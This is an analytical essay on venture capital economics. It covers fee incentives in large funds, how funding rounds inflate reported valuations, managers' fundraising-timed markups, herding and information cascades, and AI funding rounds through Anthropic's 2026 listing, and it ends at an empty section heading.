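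Lightspeed raised $9 billion in 2025, its largest total for any year, according to *AI, Megadeals, and the Making of a Concentrated Venture Market* (Stanford, 2025). Founders Fund, Thrive Capital and Andreessen Horowitz together raised almost half of all US venture fund money in the first half of 2026.

Even Benchmark, which Bill Gurley said had resisted the lure of higher fees, has started raising more money. *Benchmark breaks its own rule with a $2bn raise* (Dina, 2026) reports that the firm raised $2 billion in June 2026, including $1.25 billion for its first growth fund, after two decades of funds of about $425 million. At 2%, its yearly fees would rise from $8.5 million to $40 million. This is consistent with the critics' account, but also with the simpler explanation that Benchmark could no longer keep its place in the best companies with small cheques.

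Funds of $500 million or more make up about 6% of those closed since 2018. PitchBook's estimates put their share of all uninvested venture money at 52% to 59%, up from about 40% a decade ago. In 2025, 92 first-time funds closed, down from 477 in 2022. The median firm that raised a fund in 2025 made it just under 25% larger than its last, one of the smallest increases in ten years.

Nearly every manager has the fee incentive, but few have been able to act on it. Limited partners decide who can, and many have their own reasons to prefer large funds. Founder Collective's *What’s Good for Sovereign Wealth Funds Isn’t Necessarily Good for Founders* argues that investors with tens of billions of dollars must place money in large amounts and barely notice a $1 billion exit. Carta's *VC Math Is Not Broken It's Just Not One Asset Class Anymore* gives the example of an investor with $1 billion for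 venture capital. That investor could put it all into one $20 billion fund, or $25 million into each of 40 funds of $100 million. The second option requires vetting 40 managers and supplying a quarter of each fund's capital.

### The pressure to invest what a fund has raised

After fees, a $5 billion fund has about $4 billion to invest, or $1.3 billion a year for three years. In 2025 the median round was $15 million at Series A, usually the first round after seed, and $100 million at Series D or later. To invest $1.3 billion a year in rounds of those sizes, the fund would have to supply all the money for 89 Series A rounds or 13 late-stage rounds, and deciding on 13 takes far less of the partners' time.

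Waiting for better opportunities can reduce a manager's income. Where the fee later depends on the money invested, commitments that the manager never uses stop producing fees. A manager who has invested only half of a fund will also struggle to explain why investors should commit to another. By mid-2025, venture funds between two and five years old still held $166 billion uninvested, a record according to Stanford and colleagues.

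A large fund may also check companies less thoroughly. Hudson (2025) writes in *Reflections from Our 2025 AGM* that missing a winner costs the manager of a large fund much more than backing a few companies that disappoint, and that examining a startup's revenue closely may hurt the fund's chances of getting into a popular deal. Hudson runs Precursor, an early-stage firm that competes with these funds for attention, but his reasoning follows directly from the power law.

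Larger funds also write small cheques. Stanford found that five of the 20 most active seed investors in 2025 were firms with multibillion-dollar funds. A seed investment is too small to affect such a fund's results directly, so its main value is probably the chance to invest much more later.

Fees cannot explain the largest AI rounds either. Stanford attributes much of the money in the four biggest US deals of 2025 to large technology companies, which earn no management fees. Some limited partners also buy shares directly alongside their funds, partly to pay lower fees, according to PitchBook's *LP Co-Investments in US VC* (2026).

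### The large firms' reply

Erik Torenberg, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, defends large funds in *The Case for Scaling Venture* (2026). He argues that companies stay private longer, so private investors now provide money that would once have come from the stock market. Many companies also need expensive equipment from the start, such as the computing power OpenAI uses. He says about 150 companies a year now reach $100 million in revenue, up from about 15 in the past, and that the largest are worth far more than earlier winners.

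There is good evidence that successful companies need a lot of capital. The median company that exits for more than $500 million has raised $323.7 million, according to Foley & Lardner. A $100 million fund cannot supply much of that.

Torenberg also says that the best firms spend their fees on services that founders want, including recruiting and introductions to customers. In *Expanding the a16z Growth Fund and Platform*, his colleagues George and Raghuram (2026) describe new help with sales, marketing and pricing. They say the opportunity for a founder at this stage is to "keep growing *really aggressively*". The fees may well be good value for founders, but these services are designed to produce the rapid growth that the critics worry about.

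The reply explains why companies need more money, but it explains less well why limited partners should pay a full management fee on it. If a company needs $500 million, limited partners could provide some of it directly at a lower cost, as those who invest alongside their funds already do. Torenberg would answer that founders choose the firms that help them most, and that limited partners must go through those firms to reach the best companies.

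### Whether larger funds perform worse

The older evidence favours small funds. Mulcahy and colleagues found that only four of the 30 venture funds larger than $400 million in the Kauffman Foundation's portfolio beat an index of small listed companies. But Walker (2025), in *What Percent of VC Funds Hit the 3x Net Target*, found that small funds often fall short too. Among nearly 2,000 US funds of between $1 million and $100 million, only a minority from each starting year had reached three times their investors' money after fees, even with unsold holdings counted at their reported value.

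Torenberg says that some firms have made more than ten times their money on a $1 billion fund, and that if venture capital had grown too big, the largest firms would have poor returns. He doesn't name the funds or say how much of the gain investors have received in cash. The Information's *How Andreessen Horowitz Turned Its AI Bets Into an $8 Billion Bonanza* gives a more specific example. SpaceX bought the coding company Cursor, and Stripe agreed to buy OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Together, the deals are worth more than $8 billion to Andreessen Horowitz. That is over half of what the firm raised in January, although it made these investments from earlier funds.

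Some of the critics' assumptions are out of date. JSV's *Capital is disappearing into black holes* calculated that one very large firm "just needs to show up for work" to earn $2 billion in fees. To earn another $2 billion in carried interest, it would have to own 10% of companies worth $220 billion at exit. JSV thought this almost impossible because no US venture-backed company had exited at more than $100 billion. SpaceX has since listed at a far higher value. The limited partners who gave Hudson the best case for giant funds in 2025 had based it on companies reaching $1 trillion.

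Investors in giant funds may also accept lower returns. The $20 billion fund in tremendous.blog's example would earn 11.6% a year if it tripled its money over ten years, one percentage point more than the Nasdaq has averaged over four decades. The blog calls that a poor reward for tying up money for so long. Carta replies that investors in such a fund don't necessarily expect it to triple, and that a fund can keep its shares in a company after the company goes public and gain if they rise.

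Comparing large funds with small ones can't establish whether size lowers returns, because managers can usually raise a large fund only after doing well with a small one. A lower return on the large fund might come from its size, from higher prices across the market or from the end of a lucky streak. A fairer test would follow many firms as their funds grew and compare the cash they returned to investors, after fees, with the cash returned by firms that started in the same years and stayed small. The multibillion-dollar funds of 2025 and 2026 are too young for that test because they probably won't have returned most of their cash until the mid-2030s.

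## Whether reported values mislead, and how they feed the next fund

Until a fund sells its shares, its limited partners have to judge it by the value its manager reports for them. The manager usually takes that value from the latest funding round, in which somebody else bought a small part of the company, often on better terms than the fund's.

### How a small purchase reprices a whole company

Suppose a company has 10 million shares worth $10 each, or $100 million. A fund paid $10 million for a million of them, a 10% stake. A new investor then puts in $50 million at a post-money valuation of $1 billion. The existing shares are therefore worth the other $950 million, or $95 each, and the new investor gets about 526,000 shares. The fund still has its million shares, now 9.5% of the company, and reports them at $95 million, a paper gain of $85 million.

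The newcomer's $50 million investment raised the company's reported value by $900 million. The other $850 million comes from applying the new price to shares that nobody traded.

Suppose the fund has called $70 million from its limited partners and values its other companies at their cost of $50 million. Revaluing this stake from $10 million to $95 million raises the fund's paper multiple from (50 + 10) / 70 = 0.86 to (50 + 95) / 70 = 2.07, while its cash multiple stays at zero. If the new investor paid twice what the shares were worth, the true multiple is (50 + 47.5) / 70 = 1.39.

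Gornall and Strebulaev (2017), in *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality*, heard from several large limited partners that many venture funds mark their holdings to the latest round in this way. Mutual funds that own private shares do much the same. They change the price of a holding only once every two and a half quarters on average, and raise it sharply when the company sells new shares, according to *Private Company Valuations by Mutual Funds*. A reported value can therefore be too low as easily as too high between rounds.

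### Why the headline price is too high

New investors often get rights that older shareholders lack. Suppose an investor pays $100 million for 10% of a company, giving the company a headline valuation of $1 billion. The investor also gets a liquidation preference that ranks ahead of all other shareholders. A buyer is equally likely to pay $1.5 billion or $50 million for the company. The investor would receive 10% of the higher price, which is $150 million, or all $50 million of the lower one. The average payout is $100 million, so the investor paid a fair price.

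But the average sale price is $775 million. The other shareholders own 90% of the company and can expect $675 million on average, compared with the $900 million implied by the headline valuation. Without the preference, the new investor's 10% would be worth $77.5 million. The remaining $22.5 million of the investor's $100 million pays for protection, and the post-money formula values every share as if it had that protection.

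Gornall and Strebulaev (2020) applied this reasoning to 135 US unicorns. They took the terms from the companies' legal charters, assumed that the newest investors had paid a fair price, and calculated each company's value on that assumption. In the published version of the study, headline valuations averaged 48% above fair value, and 14 companies had headline valuations more than double their fair value. The headline valuations overstated the value of common shares by even more. Of the 135 companies, 65 had a fair value below $1 billion.

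The average gives small companies as much weight as large ones. In the 2017 draft, the mean headline valuation was $3.3 billion and the mean fair value was $2.6 billion, so the sample's combined value was overstated by about 27%.

The size of the error depends on the terms. For a typical $1 billion company whose new investors put in $100 million and have only the standard right to their money back, the draft gives a fair value of $771 million, so the $1 billion valuation is 30% too high. Promising the new investors twice their money back raises the overstatement to 94%. A larger investment reduces the overstatement, to 14% if they put in $400 million instead.

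The payments company Square shows how far apart the two values can be. In October 2014 it sold new shares at $15.46 each, for a headline valuation of $6 billion, while the model's estimate was $2.2 billion. Square promised the buyers at least $15.46 a share in a sale and $18.56 in a stock market listing. When it listed at $9 a share thirteen months later, it had to give those buyers another $93 million of stock.

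A headline valuation can rise while a company loses value. SpaceX raised its valuation by 36% in August 2008, after several failed launches, by promising new investors twice their money back. Gornall and Strebulaev estimate that its fair value had fallen by 67% since the previous round.

Their method can't detect when a new investor overpaid, because it assumes the price was fair. The 48% figure also doesn't mean that every fund overstates its holdings by that much. A fund that owns the newest shares can fairly report them at the price it paid. The error arises when a fund applies that price to older shares with weaker rights. Preferred shares usually convert to common shares when a company lists, so their extra protection is worth little in a company that will almost certainly list at a higher price.

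### Raising a fund before the last one has paid

Venture managers usually start raising their next fund before the current one has returned much cash. *Interim Fund Performance and Fundraising in Private Equity* (Barber and Yasuda, 2015) covers 450 US venture funds and 425 buyout funds raised between 1993 and 2009. The median fund returned no cash for about its first ten quarters, and some venture managers had raised their next fund by then.

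Limited partners deal with this by comparing a fund with others that started in the same year. Barber and Yasuda did the same, ranking each fund every quarter by its paper multiple. Venture managers whose current fund was in the top quartile raised another at 4.5 times the rate of those in the bottom quartile. The researchers controlled for each fund's eventual performance, so the result doesn't just show that good managers raise money more easily.

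A high rank helped most when the manager was small or new, or had no earlier success. For these managers, it also mattered whether the fund had already sold some companies at a profit. Limited partners evidently know that a sale is better evidence than a markup, but they still reward markups, as critics of venture capital maintain.

### What managers report while they raise money

Managers could also improve their rank by overstating the value of their holdings. Bruce Karpati, then a senior enforcement official at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, said in 2013 that the agency had seen managers write up assets while raising a fund and write them down soon afterwards.

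Jenkinson, Sousa and Stucke, in *How Fair are the Valuations of Private Equity Funds?*, looked for this pattern in the quarterly records of funds backed by CalPERS, California's pension fund for public employees. On average, managers' interim values understated later payouts by 35%, according to Fortune's *Private equity's fundraising spin* (2013). But managers inflated values while they were raising a new fund, and the excess gradually disappeared after the fund closed.

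Reported values can be cautious on average without contradicting Gornall and Strebulaev, who valued companies on the day of a funding round, when the headline price is newest and overstates value most. A fund may then keep that price for a year or more while the company grows. The samples also differ, since Jenkinson and colleagues studied private equity in general, including buyout funds.

Barber and Yasuda found that a venture fund's rank peaked just as its manager finished raising the next fund, and then fell. The peak was greatest among funds that had sold a lot, which could have an innocent explanation. A manager might sell the fund's best company, use that success to raise money and then see the fund slip in the rankings because its other companies are only average. But the peak also appeared among lesser-known managers who had sold little, and they later marked their holdings down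 more often and by larger amounts.

The researchers also calculated what an investor would have earned by buying into a fund at its reported value and holding until the end. Buyout funds did worse if the investor bought while the manager was raising money. Venture funds also seemed to do worse, but the difference could have been chance. The published version, Barber and Yasuda (2017), also concludes that managers time their fundraising around sales and manage their reported values.

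A manager can also mislead investors by leaving an inaccurate value unchanged. In *Managing Performance Signals Through Delay*, Chakraborty and Ewens studied venture firms' decisions about individual companies and found that write-offs doubled after a firm had raised its new fund, and that firms put more money into their weaker companies. They rejected two other explanations: that managers were saving up bad news to release together, and that managers were too busy with the new fund. They note in the appendix that most databases don't record when a startup failed, so they had to estimate some of the dates.

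Chakraborty and Ewens found delay among firms with both long and short records, whereas Barber and Yasuda found exaggeration mainly among lesser-known managers. Both findings could be right, because established managers risk their reputations by inventing a gain but can easily defend giving a struggling company another six months.

Limited partners don't always believe the values managers report. Barber and Yasuda summarise a 2015 study by Brown, Gredil and Kaplan, who compared managers who raised another fund with managers who failed to. The successful managers' returns, measured against the stock market, did not decline around the time they raised money. The unsuccessful managers' returns peaked and then fell late in the fund's life. Brown and colleagues concluded that desperate managers had inflated their funds' reported values and that limited partners had turned them down anyway. The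 limited partners may also have rejected some of these managers for other reasons, before their portfolio companies ran into trouble.

Together, the studies suggest that pressure to show early gains is widespread but outright exaggeration is limited. Their data come from funds raised long before the AI boom, when rounds were smaller and companies went public sooner.

### Anthropic's prices before its listing

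Every three to six months, Anthropic announced a new and much higher valuation. The table shows these valuations and the new money in each round. The last column subtracts the new money from the valuation to estimate how much existing shares gained since the previous row. The estimate is slightly too high because it ignores shares issued to employees and in smaller deals. For the listing, the table uses the $81.3 billion that CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) gives for the public offering. This figure leaves out some additional shares and the private sale to chip and cloud companies.

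| Date | Valuation | New money | Estimated rise in existing shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | $61.5 billion | $3.5 billion | |
| September 2025 | $183 billion | $13 billion | 2.8 times |
| February 2026 | $380 billion | $30 billion | 1.9 times |
| May 2026 | $965 billion | $65 billion | 2.4 times |
| November 2026 (listing) | $1.5 trillion | $81.3 billion | 1.5 times |

In every case, new investors bought only 5% to 8% of the company. A fund that invested in March 2025 could have reported more than ten times its money by May 2026 without receiving any cash. The valuation rose 24-fold between the first row and the last, but at the listing Notable Capital's stake, bought at the $61.5 billion price, was worth only about 15 times what the fund had paid. New shares account for most of the difference.

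Special terms probably explain little of the increase. Forge, a marketplace for private shares, lists a standard preference of one times the money invested for the main part of the May round. Anthropic's annualised revenue, a recent period's sales scaled up to a full year, also more than tripled while its valuation rose two and a half times. PitchBook puts that revenue at $14 billion in February 2026 and $47 billion in late May.

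Even so, PitchBook thought the May price of $965 billion was too high. Its central estimate in June was $550 billion to $875 billion, and it calculated that the May price made sense only if Anthropic's revenue reached $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030. Five months later, public investors paid a price within PitchBook's most optimistic range, $1.15 trillion to $1.65 trillion.

### One round at two prices

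Some AI startups now produce a markup within a single round. The space data centre company Starcloud announced in March 2026 that it had raised $170 million at a valuation of $1.1 billion. Newcomer's *AI Frenzy Brings Dual Valuation Deals into the Mainstream* reports that Benchmark alone bought the first part of the round, at a valuation of $250 million. Other investors bought in days later at more than four times that valuation.

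Aaru, which simulates customers for market research, also sold the same equity at two prices. Temkin's *Why AI Startups Are Selling the Same Equity at Two Different Prices* reports that Redpoint invested most of its money at a $450 million valuation and the rest at $1 billion, the price other firms paid. The investor Jason Shuman told Temkin that a very high headline valuation can scare other firms away from backing a company's rivals.

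Suppose the lead investor buys 4 million shares at $10 and another million at $20. It has paid $60 million but can report $100 million by valuing all its shares at the higher price. That is a 67% gain, although nothing about the company has changed.

The higher price is sometimes justified. In Foley & Lardner's *The Art of the Two-Step*, the lawyer Louis Lehot gives the example of a startup that signs an important partnership between the two sales. He also says that some institutional investors already refuse to join such rounds.

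Estimates vary widely on how common the practice is. One investor told Newcomer that about a quarter of the deals he had seen in recent months had two prices, and six others gave similar estimates. Lehot cites data from Carta, which keeps share records for startups, showing just 20 such deals in six to twelve months. Investors who compete for the most popular startups probably see far more of them than the average investor does.

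Limited partners can ask a manager what the fund paid on average, but someone deciding whether to join a startup may know only the headline valuation. In the Square example, employees who subtracted the exercise price of their options from the latest share price would have valued each option at $6.34, compared with $2.85 under Gornall and Strebulaev's model.

### What the listing says about other companies

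Anthropic's listing tested its private prices. Buyers in the public offering paid $83 a share, more than investors had paid in any private round, adjusted for the change in the number of shares. The price closed 17% higher on the first day, even though the main US stock indexes fell to seven-month lows, as Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*. Public buyers get no liquidation preference, so the price they pay is a better guide to the value of an ordinary share than the price in a private round.

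It is still a price set by trading in a small part of the company. The shares in the public offering were worth about 5% of the total valuation. That total also depends on which shares are counted. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) notes that the $1.5 trillion is fully diluted, meaning it includes shares the company has promised but not yet issued. On that basis, Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day. Bhuiyan's *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (2026) gives $1.3 trillion for the same closing price, probably because it leaves those shares out.

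The listing is much weaker evidence about companies that remain private. Suppose ten startups each have a reported value of $1 billion. Five are worth $1.2 billion each and go public, while the other five are worth $500 million each and put off listing. Together the ten are worth $8.5 billion, less than the $10 billion reported, yet the listings alone would suggest that reported values were too low.

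Investors valued the 992 unicorns at $5.7 trillion in September, and Anthropic's $965 billion was about 17% of that. If the other companies' valuations were overstated by 27% overall, like those in Gornall and Strebulaev's draft, those companies would be worth about $1 trillion less than reported. The terms of recent rounds may be milder or harsher than those of a decade ago, so this is only a rough indication of the possible overstatement. OpenAI plans to list in 2027, according to Stan, which would test another large private valuation.

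Even when a fund's paper value is accurate, the fund may have returned little cash to its investors. Notable put about 10% of the US portion of one fund into Anthropic. If that stake is worth 15 times its cost and the other US investments are worth what they cost, the US portion has a paper multiple of 0.1 × 15 + 0.9 = 2.4, before fees. If Notable had sold none of these investments, the cash multiple would be zero. If Anthropic's share price halved, the paper multiple would fall to 1.65.

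Anthropic's staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day, according to *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026). A venture fund can sell its shares or hand them to its limited partners once its own lock-up ends. Either choice raises the cash multiple, but limited partners who keep the shares can still lose much of the gain if the price falls.

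## Whether investors follow one another, and what the booms of 1999 and 2021 show

When a new investor's price raises the value of everyone else's shares, that price contains new information if the investor studied the company, but very little if the investor bought because a famous fund was buying. Economists call it herding when people invest because others do, rather than on their own information.

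### Why investors crowd into the same deals

Ten funds that want shares in the same AI lab may each have seen its revenue triple and decided independently to invest, rather than followed one another. *Venture Capital Booms and Startup Financing* (Janeway, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2021) reviews the research on this question. In one study of the years 1975 to 1998, the venture firms with the most experience in an industry invested more in it when stock market conditions favoured it, and their results did not suffer.

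Investors can also treat other people's decisions as evidence. Suppose a startup is equally likely to be good or bad, and an investor who studies it reaches the right verdict 70% of the time. Investors decide one after another, and each sees the earlier decisions but not the reasons for them. The first two like the company and invest. The third studies it and concludes it is bad. That verdict cancels one of the two positive ones, which leaves a 70% chance that the company is good, so the third investor invests anyway. The fourth learns nothing new from the third's decision, so the fourth and everyone after face the same choice. Economists call this an information cascade.

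If the company is bad, there is a 9% chance that the first two investors both back it. If they disagree, their decisions cancel out and the next two start over. The overall chance that everyone ends up backing a bad company is about 16%. If 25 investors instead pooled their verdicts and followed the majority, they would be wrong less than 2% of the time.

A rising price can stop a cascade. Say the company is worth $100 million if it is good and nothing if it is bad. After two positive verdicts, the chance that it is good is 84%, so it could ask for a price of $84 million. The third investor, who thinks it is worth $70 million, would refuse. This correction is slow in venture rounds because a company usually sells the whole round at one price. Investors also tend to turn companies down privately, so if five funds said no before two said yes, the next investor may have heard only about the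 two.

Managers may also follow others to protect their reputations, a motive the economist Moreno de Barreda sums up as "share the blame" in the lecture slides *Reputational Herding* (2011). Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that a manager who worries about what future employers will think can gain by copying other managers and ignoring useful private information. Their model assumes that able managers all see part of the same truth, while the rest see only noise.

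A small example shows how strong the motive can be. In it, half of all managers are able. The able ones all see the same evidence, which is right 80% of the time, while the others' evidence is no better than a coin toss. Limited partners watch two managers decide on the same deal and later learn whether it was good. If each manager followed their own evidence, the limited partners should judge the first manager as follows.

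| How the first manager did | Chance that this manager is able |
|---|---|
| Right, and so was the other | 65% |
| Right alone | 53% |
| Wrong, and so was the other | 46% |
| Wrong alone | 13% |

A mistake that others also made does little harm to this manager's reputation, because able managers are sometimes misled together, but a mistake made alone looks like bad judgement. A manager who privately doubts a popular deal therefore has a reason to join it. Limited partners who know that a manager always copies others learn nothing from the manager's failures, so their estimate stays at 50%, which is far better for the manager than 13%.

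Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) later corrected the argument by showing that managers in the model would nearly always have a reason to copy, even if able managers did not see the same evidence. The first manager's choice is a hint about the right answer, and the second wants to appear to have seen that answer too. Devenow and Welch (1996) add that managers may "hide in the herd" so that nobody can assess them, or join it to prove their quality. Either motive could explain a fund's stake in a popular AI lab.

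These models show that herding can be rational for a manager even when it wastes society's money, but not how often fund managers herd. Good information, cascades and concern for reputation can all produce the same list of investors, and a researcher could distinguish them only by knowing each firm's reasoning.

### When fear of missing out makes sense

The fear of missing out is partly reasonable, given how much a missed winner costs a fund. The ambitious plan described earlier, with its 5% chance of a 60-fold return, returns an average of 3 times the investment, compared with 1.8 times for the steady plan. A fund that rejects such a plan because the company will probably fail is making a mistake.

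The fear stops making sense when the price rises too far. If rival bidders double it, a success returns only 30 times the money and the average return drops to 1.5 times the money, which is worse than the steady plan. The two plans are equally good when the price has risen by two thirds. But nobody knows whether the chance of success is 5%. An investor who sees eager rivals may decide it must be 10%, which would make even the doubled price look cheap.

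Fundraising can lead managers to keep buying after the price has become too high to justify. Suppose nine of ten competing funds buy at the doubled price and the tenth does not. The tenth will usually end up ahead, because the company usually fails. But limited partners compare the funds years before the outcome is known. If the company is popular enough to sell its next shares at a higher price, the nine buyers can report a markup while they raise their next funds, and the tenth cannot.

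Other investors' enthusiasm can also make a startup more valuable, since most startups need several rounds of funding before they can cover their own costs. Suppose a company has a 10% chance of returning 60 times the first investors' money if it can always raise more. Its average return is then 6 times their money. If it has only an even chance of raising more, however good its work is, the average falls to 3 times. Janeway and colleagues call this danger financing risk. It gives early investors a sound reason to choose fields that later investors like.

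Through financing risk, one investor's impatience could also spread to others. If a lab delays a model for safety tests and a large backer drops out of its next round, other investors may not know whether the backer disliked the delay or found a fault in the model. Some might leave only because they expect others to leave.

### What a flood of money does to startups

Money can flow into venture capital for reasons unrelated to startups. For example, a pension fund might have $10 billion and aim to keep 15% of it in venture capital. If its other investments rise by 20%, it must put another $255 million into venture capital to stay on target, even if its view of startups hasn't changed.

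The economists Paul Gompers and Josh Lerner used shifts of this kind to separate the effect of more money from that of better opportunities. They studied more than 4,000 startups with reported valuations from 1987 to 1995 and found, according to Janeway and colleagues, that doubling the money committed to venture funds raised startup valuations by 7% to 20%.

That effect is too small to explain recent AI prices. The annual rate of US venture investment roughly quadrupled between 2023 and the first nine months of 2026. If investment affects prices as commitments did, that increase would raise valuations by 14% to 44%. Anthropic's existing shares rose about 2.8-fold in six months of 2025. But the old estimate is an average for ordinary startups, and the effect could be much stronger when most of the money goes to a few companies.

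Booms also change which startups get money. In a 2013 study covered by the same review, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf found that startups funded in hot markets were more likely to fail. Those that survived and went public were valued more highly than other companies that listed in the same year, and they did better on patents. The pattern held among investments made by the same venture firm, so inexperienced newcomers cannot fully explain it. It also held when something other than new technology caused the increase in funding. Investors seem more willing to try risky ideas when they expect startups to raise later rounds easily.

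A higher failure rate therefore doesn't prove that money was wasted. Suppose 20 of 100 startups succeed in a normal year and each is worth $10 million, or $200 million in total. In a boom, only 12 of 100 succeed, but each is worth $18 million, or $216 million in total. The boom produced more failures and slightly more value. This supports the defenders of venture capital, although some of the survivors' extra value could come from the larger sums they raised.

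*Short-Term America Revisited* (Gompers and Lerner, 2003) is less favourable to booms. It examined patents in twenty US manufacturing industries between 1965 and 1992. A dollar of venture money increased patenting about 15% less in the most overheated 1% of cases, where a case is one industry in one year. The two findings are compatible because a boom can pay for a few more breakthroughs and many more copies of the same idea. Neither study examined whether the extra risk fell on anyone besides the investors.

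### The internet boom of 1999 and 2000

Investors committed $10 billion to US venture funds in 1995 and $106 billion in 2000. By 2002 commitments had fallen back below $10 billion. These totals come from *Venture Capital Fund Performance and the IPO Market*, which uses the cash records of two large limited partners that invested in 387 venture funds.

The boom began when the spread of the web in the mid-1990s created many more companies worth funding than existing venture firms could handle, and those firms earned extraordinary returns. Gompers and Lerner explain that large sums reached the market years after the best opportunities because it takes years to tell how good a venture investment is, and a limited partner that wants to invest more must wait until funds are raising money again. Similarly, after the stock market crash of October 1987, money continued to flow into venture funds at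 a rising rate until the last quarter of 1989.

By 1999, internet companies were taking 39% of all venture money and telecommunications companies another 17%. Investors funded nine online pet food suppliers, while companies in advanced materials and energy technology struggled to raise money. Gompers and Lerner suggest that stock market investors had valued some companies as if they had no competitors, and that venture investors took those prices as a guide.

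The number of venture-backed listings approached a record, and more of the companies were unprofitable than ever before. In the records of the two limited partners, the median fund earned 76% a year if it sold when the market for new listings was favourable, and 9% a year otherwise. These two partners had unusually good access to the best funds, so the typical investor probably earned less in both cases.

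Insiders sold heavily near the market's peak. Venture funds distributed less than $4 billion of cash and shares to their investors in the third quarter of 1999 and more than $20 billion in the first quarter of 2000. Janeway and colleagues describe research that links the timing of the crash to the end of lock-ups. The Nasdaq index, which includes many technology companies, peaked in March 2000 and lost more than three quarters of its value by October 2002.

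After the crash, funds performed far worse than at any time in the previous twenty years, and unprofitable companies found it almost impossible to list. Venture firms with large losses in information technology were also more likely to stop funding their other companies, including those in biotechnology, so a sound company could fail because its investor had followed others into a different sector.

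Some of this could happen without herding. Economists have found a rush of new companies followed by a shakeout in the markets for 46 new products, from cars and televisions to penicillin, all of which went on sale well before organised venture capital existed. When nobody knows what customers want, many companies try slightly different versions, and most close once customers have chosen. The nine pet food sites might have been experiments of this kind, but they were very similar, and the ninth probably taught investors little that they hadn't learned from the first eight.

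### The boom of 2021

US venture investment fell by more than half between 2021 and 2023. Limited partners were again slow to react. Venture funds raised more in 2022 than in 2021, even though investment in companies was already falling.

Tiger Global, a New York firm that runs hedge funds and venture funds, is the investor most associated with this boom. It backed more than 300 startups in 2021, more than one every working day. It hired consultants to do much of its research, offered founders a high price within days and rarely asked for a board seat. Founders liked the speed and freedom, and other firms had to respond. Vice described a "competition to give away money" in which a few leading firms had their pick of the best deals. One person told Vice that investors had to decide faster, check less and pay more.

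The reasoning behind Tiger's method resembles Othman's case for broad portfolios. If nobody can reliably pick the winners, a fund can reasonably spend little on checking each company. But a broad portfolio protects a fund only from picking the wrong companies, so it doesn't help if every company is too expensive.

That is what went wrong when interest rates rose in 2022 and stock market investors began paying less for growing technology companies. Suppose a software company had $20 million of yearly revenue in 2021 and investors valued it at 50 times that, or $1 billion. Two years later its revenue has doubled to $40 million, but investors will pay only ten times revenue, so it is worth $400 million, 60% less than in 2021. Tiger cut the reported value of its venture holdings by about a third in 2022.

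Many companies could no longer raise money at their old valuations and weren't profitable enough to do without it. Hopin, a British online events company whose backers included Tiger, was valued at $7.75 billion in August 2021. Demand for online events shrank after the pandemic, and in 2023 Hopin sold its events business for at most $50 million. NVCA reports a low average paper multiple for funds from 2019, which suggests that disappointing results were widespread.

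The 2021 boom is harder to interpret than the 1999 one because the pandemic and very low interest rates affected every investor at once. The crowding may have come more from shared circumstances than from imitation. The clearest sign of imitation is that venture firms changed how they worked because a competitor had become faster.

### AI rounds in 2025 and 2026

Investors are again putting very large sums into very young companies. US startups raised $42 billion in Series A rounds between January and October 2026, 60% more than a year earlier, according to *Series A funding has skyrocketed in 2026. Founders aren’t getting more chances* (Chittum, 2026). The number of rounds has barely changed from the average of about 1,200 a year between 2023 and 2025. Mirendil, an AI research lab whose co-founders came from Google and Anthropic, raised $1 billion in November. TypeSafe AI, whose co-founders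 came from OpenAI and Meta, raised $870 million the month before.

Roseanne Wincek, a co-founder of the early-stage firm Renegade Partners, told Chittum that founders with the most impressive careers now raise very large rounds "with a deck and nothing else", meaning only a set of presentation slides. A company at that stage has no customers to call and no accounts to examine, so an investor can check little except the founders. The investor then treats the fact that their former employers hired them as evidence of their quality, which is another way of relying on someone else's judgement.

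Other startups face stricter standards than before. Wincek said that $1 million of annual recurring revenue used to be enough for a Series A round, but a company now probably needs that much for a decent seed round. Investors seem to have relaxed their standards only for a small group of founders, which looks more like competition for those founders than a general loss of caution.

Rounds have also grown for reasons other than herding. Startups compete for expensive staff and scarce computing power, and Chittum cites the research firm Gartner's finding that demand from data centres more than doubled the price of computer memory in twelve months. Wincek added that big firms barely notice the difference between a $10 million cheque and a $50 million one. The larger cheque is 1% of a $5 billion fund.

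More money going to a steady number of companies fits a model that Janeway and colleagues describe. In the model, when a few large firms control most of the money for later rounds, they write bigger cheques rather than more of them. Early investors then concentrate on the startups most likely to receive one, instead of funding many different approaches. The evidence for the model comes from the years after 2014, when early-stage deals became rarer as late-stage money increased. The decline was steepest in the industries that received the most late-stage money.

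Most direct evidence on how quickly AI investors decide is anecdotal. Starcloud's two prices within days and Hudson's warning about hurried checks on revenue both come from the most contested part of the market.

Anthropic's later rounds attracted firms that usually make very different investments. Point Nine, which specialises in the earliest rounds, bought shares in February 2026 at a valuation of $380 billion. The firm admits in *Why We Invested in Anthropic* that readers might wonder whether it had lost its mind. It got the opportunity when Anthropic bought Vercept, a company in Point Nine's portfolio. At the listing price nine months later, Point Nine's shares were worth up to about 3.5 times what it had paid.

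Menlo Ventures is a different case because it already knew Anthropic. Menlo Ventures' *Tripling Down on Anthropic* (2025) explains that the firm had invested in three consecutive rounds by March 2025. As an existing shareholder, Menlo may have seen sales figures that a newcomer had not, so a newcomer who copied its purchases might benefit from better information. But existing shareholders also gain when their own purchases support a higher price, so a newcomer can't assume those purchases are impartial advice.

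### The week of Anthropic's listing

Strong demand allowed Anthropic to sell its shares at $83 each, above the initial range of $70 to $78, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic valued at US$1.5 trillion as IPO raises record US$81 billion* (2026). A company and its bankers usually set such a range, collect orders and then fix the price. Investors can infer from a higher price that others want the shares. That may be useful information, or it may start a cascade in which investors buy because others are buying.

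Many hedge funds that missed the offering bought when trading opened, 34% above the offering price. Those who did were down 20% by the end of the second day. Dina reports that the Nasdaq lost 10% that week, its worst since the start of the pandemic in 2020.

Anthropic's shares stayed above their offering price while the wider market dropped, so the fall did not show that private investors had overpaid. But investors who bought at the open, a day after those who paid the offering price, took a large loss. CNA's *GIC, one of Anthropic’s largest investors, to stay invested beyond IPO* (2026) reports that Singapore's sovereign fund planned to keep its stake. GIC may know the company well, but it also benefits if other shareholders stay calm.

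### Notable Capital's late purchase

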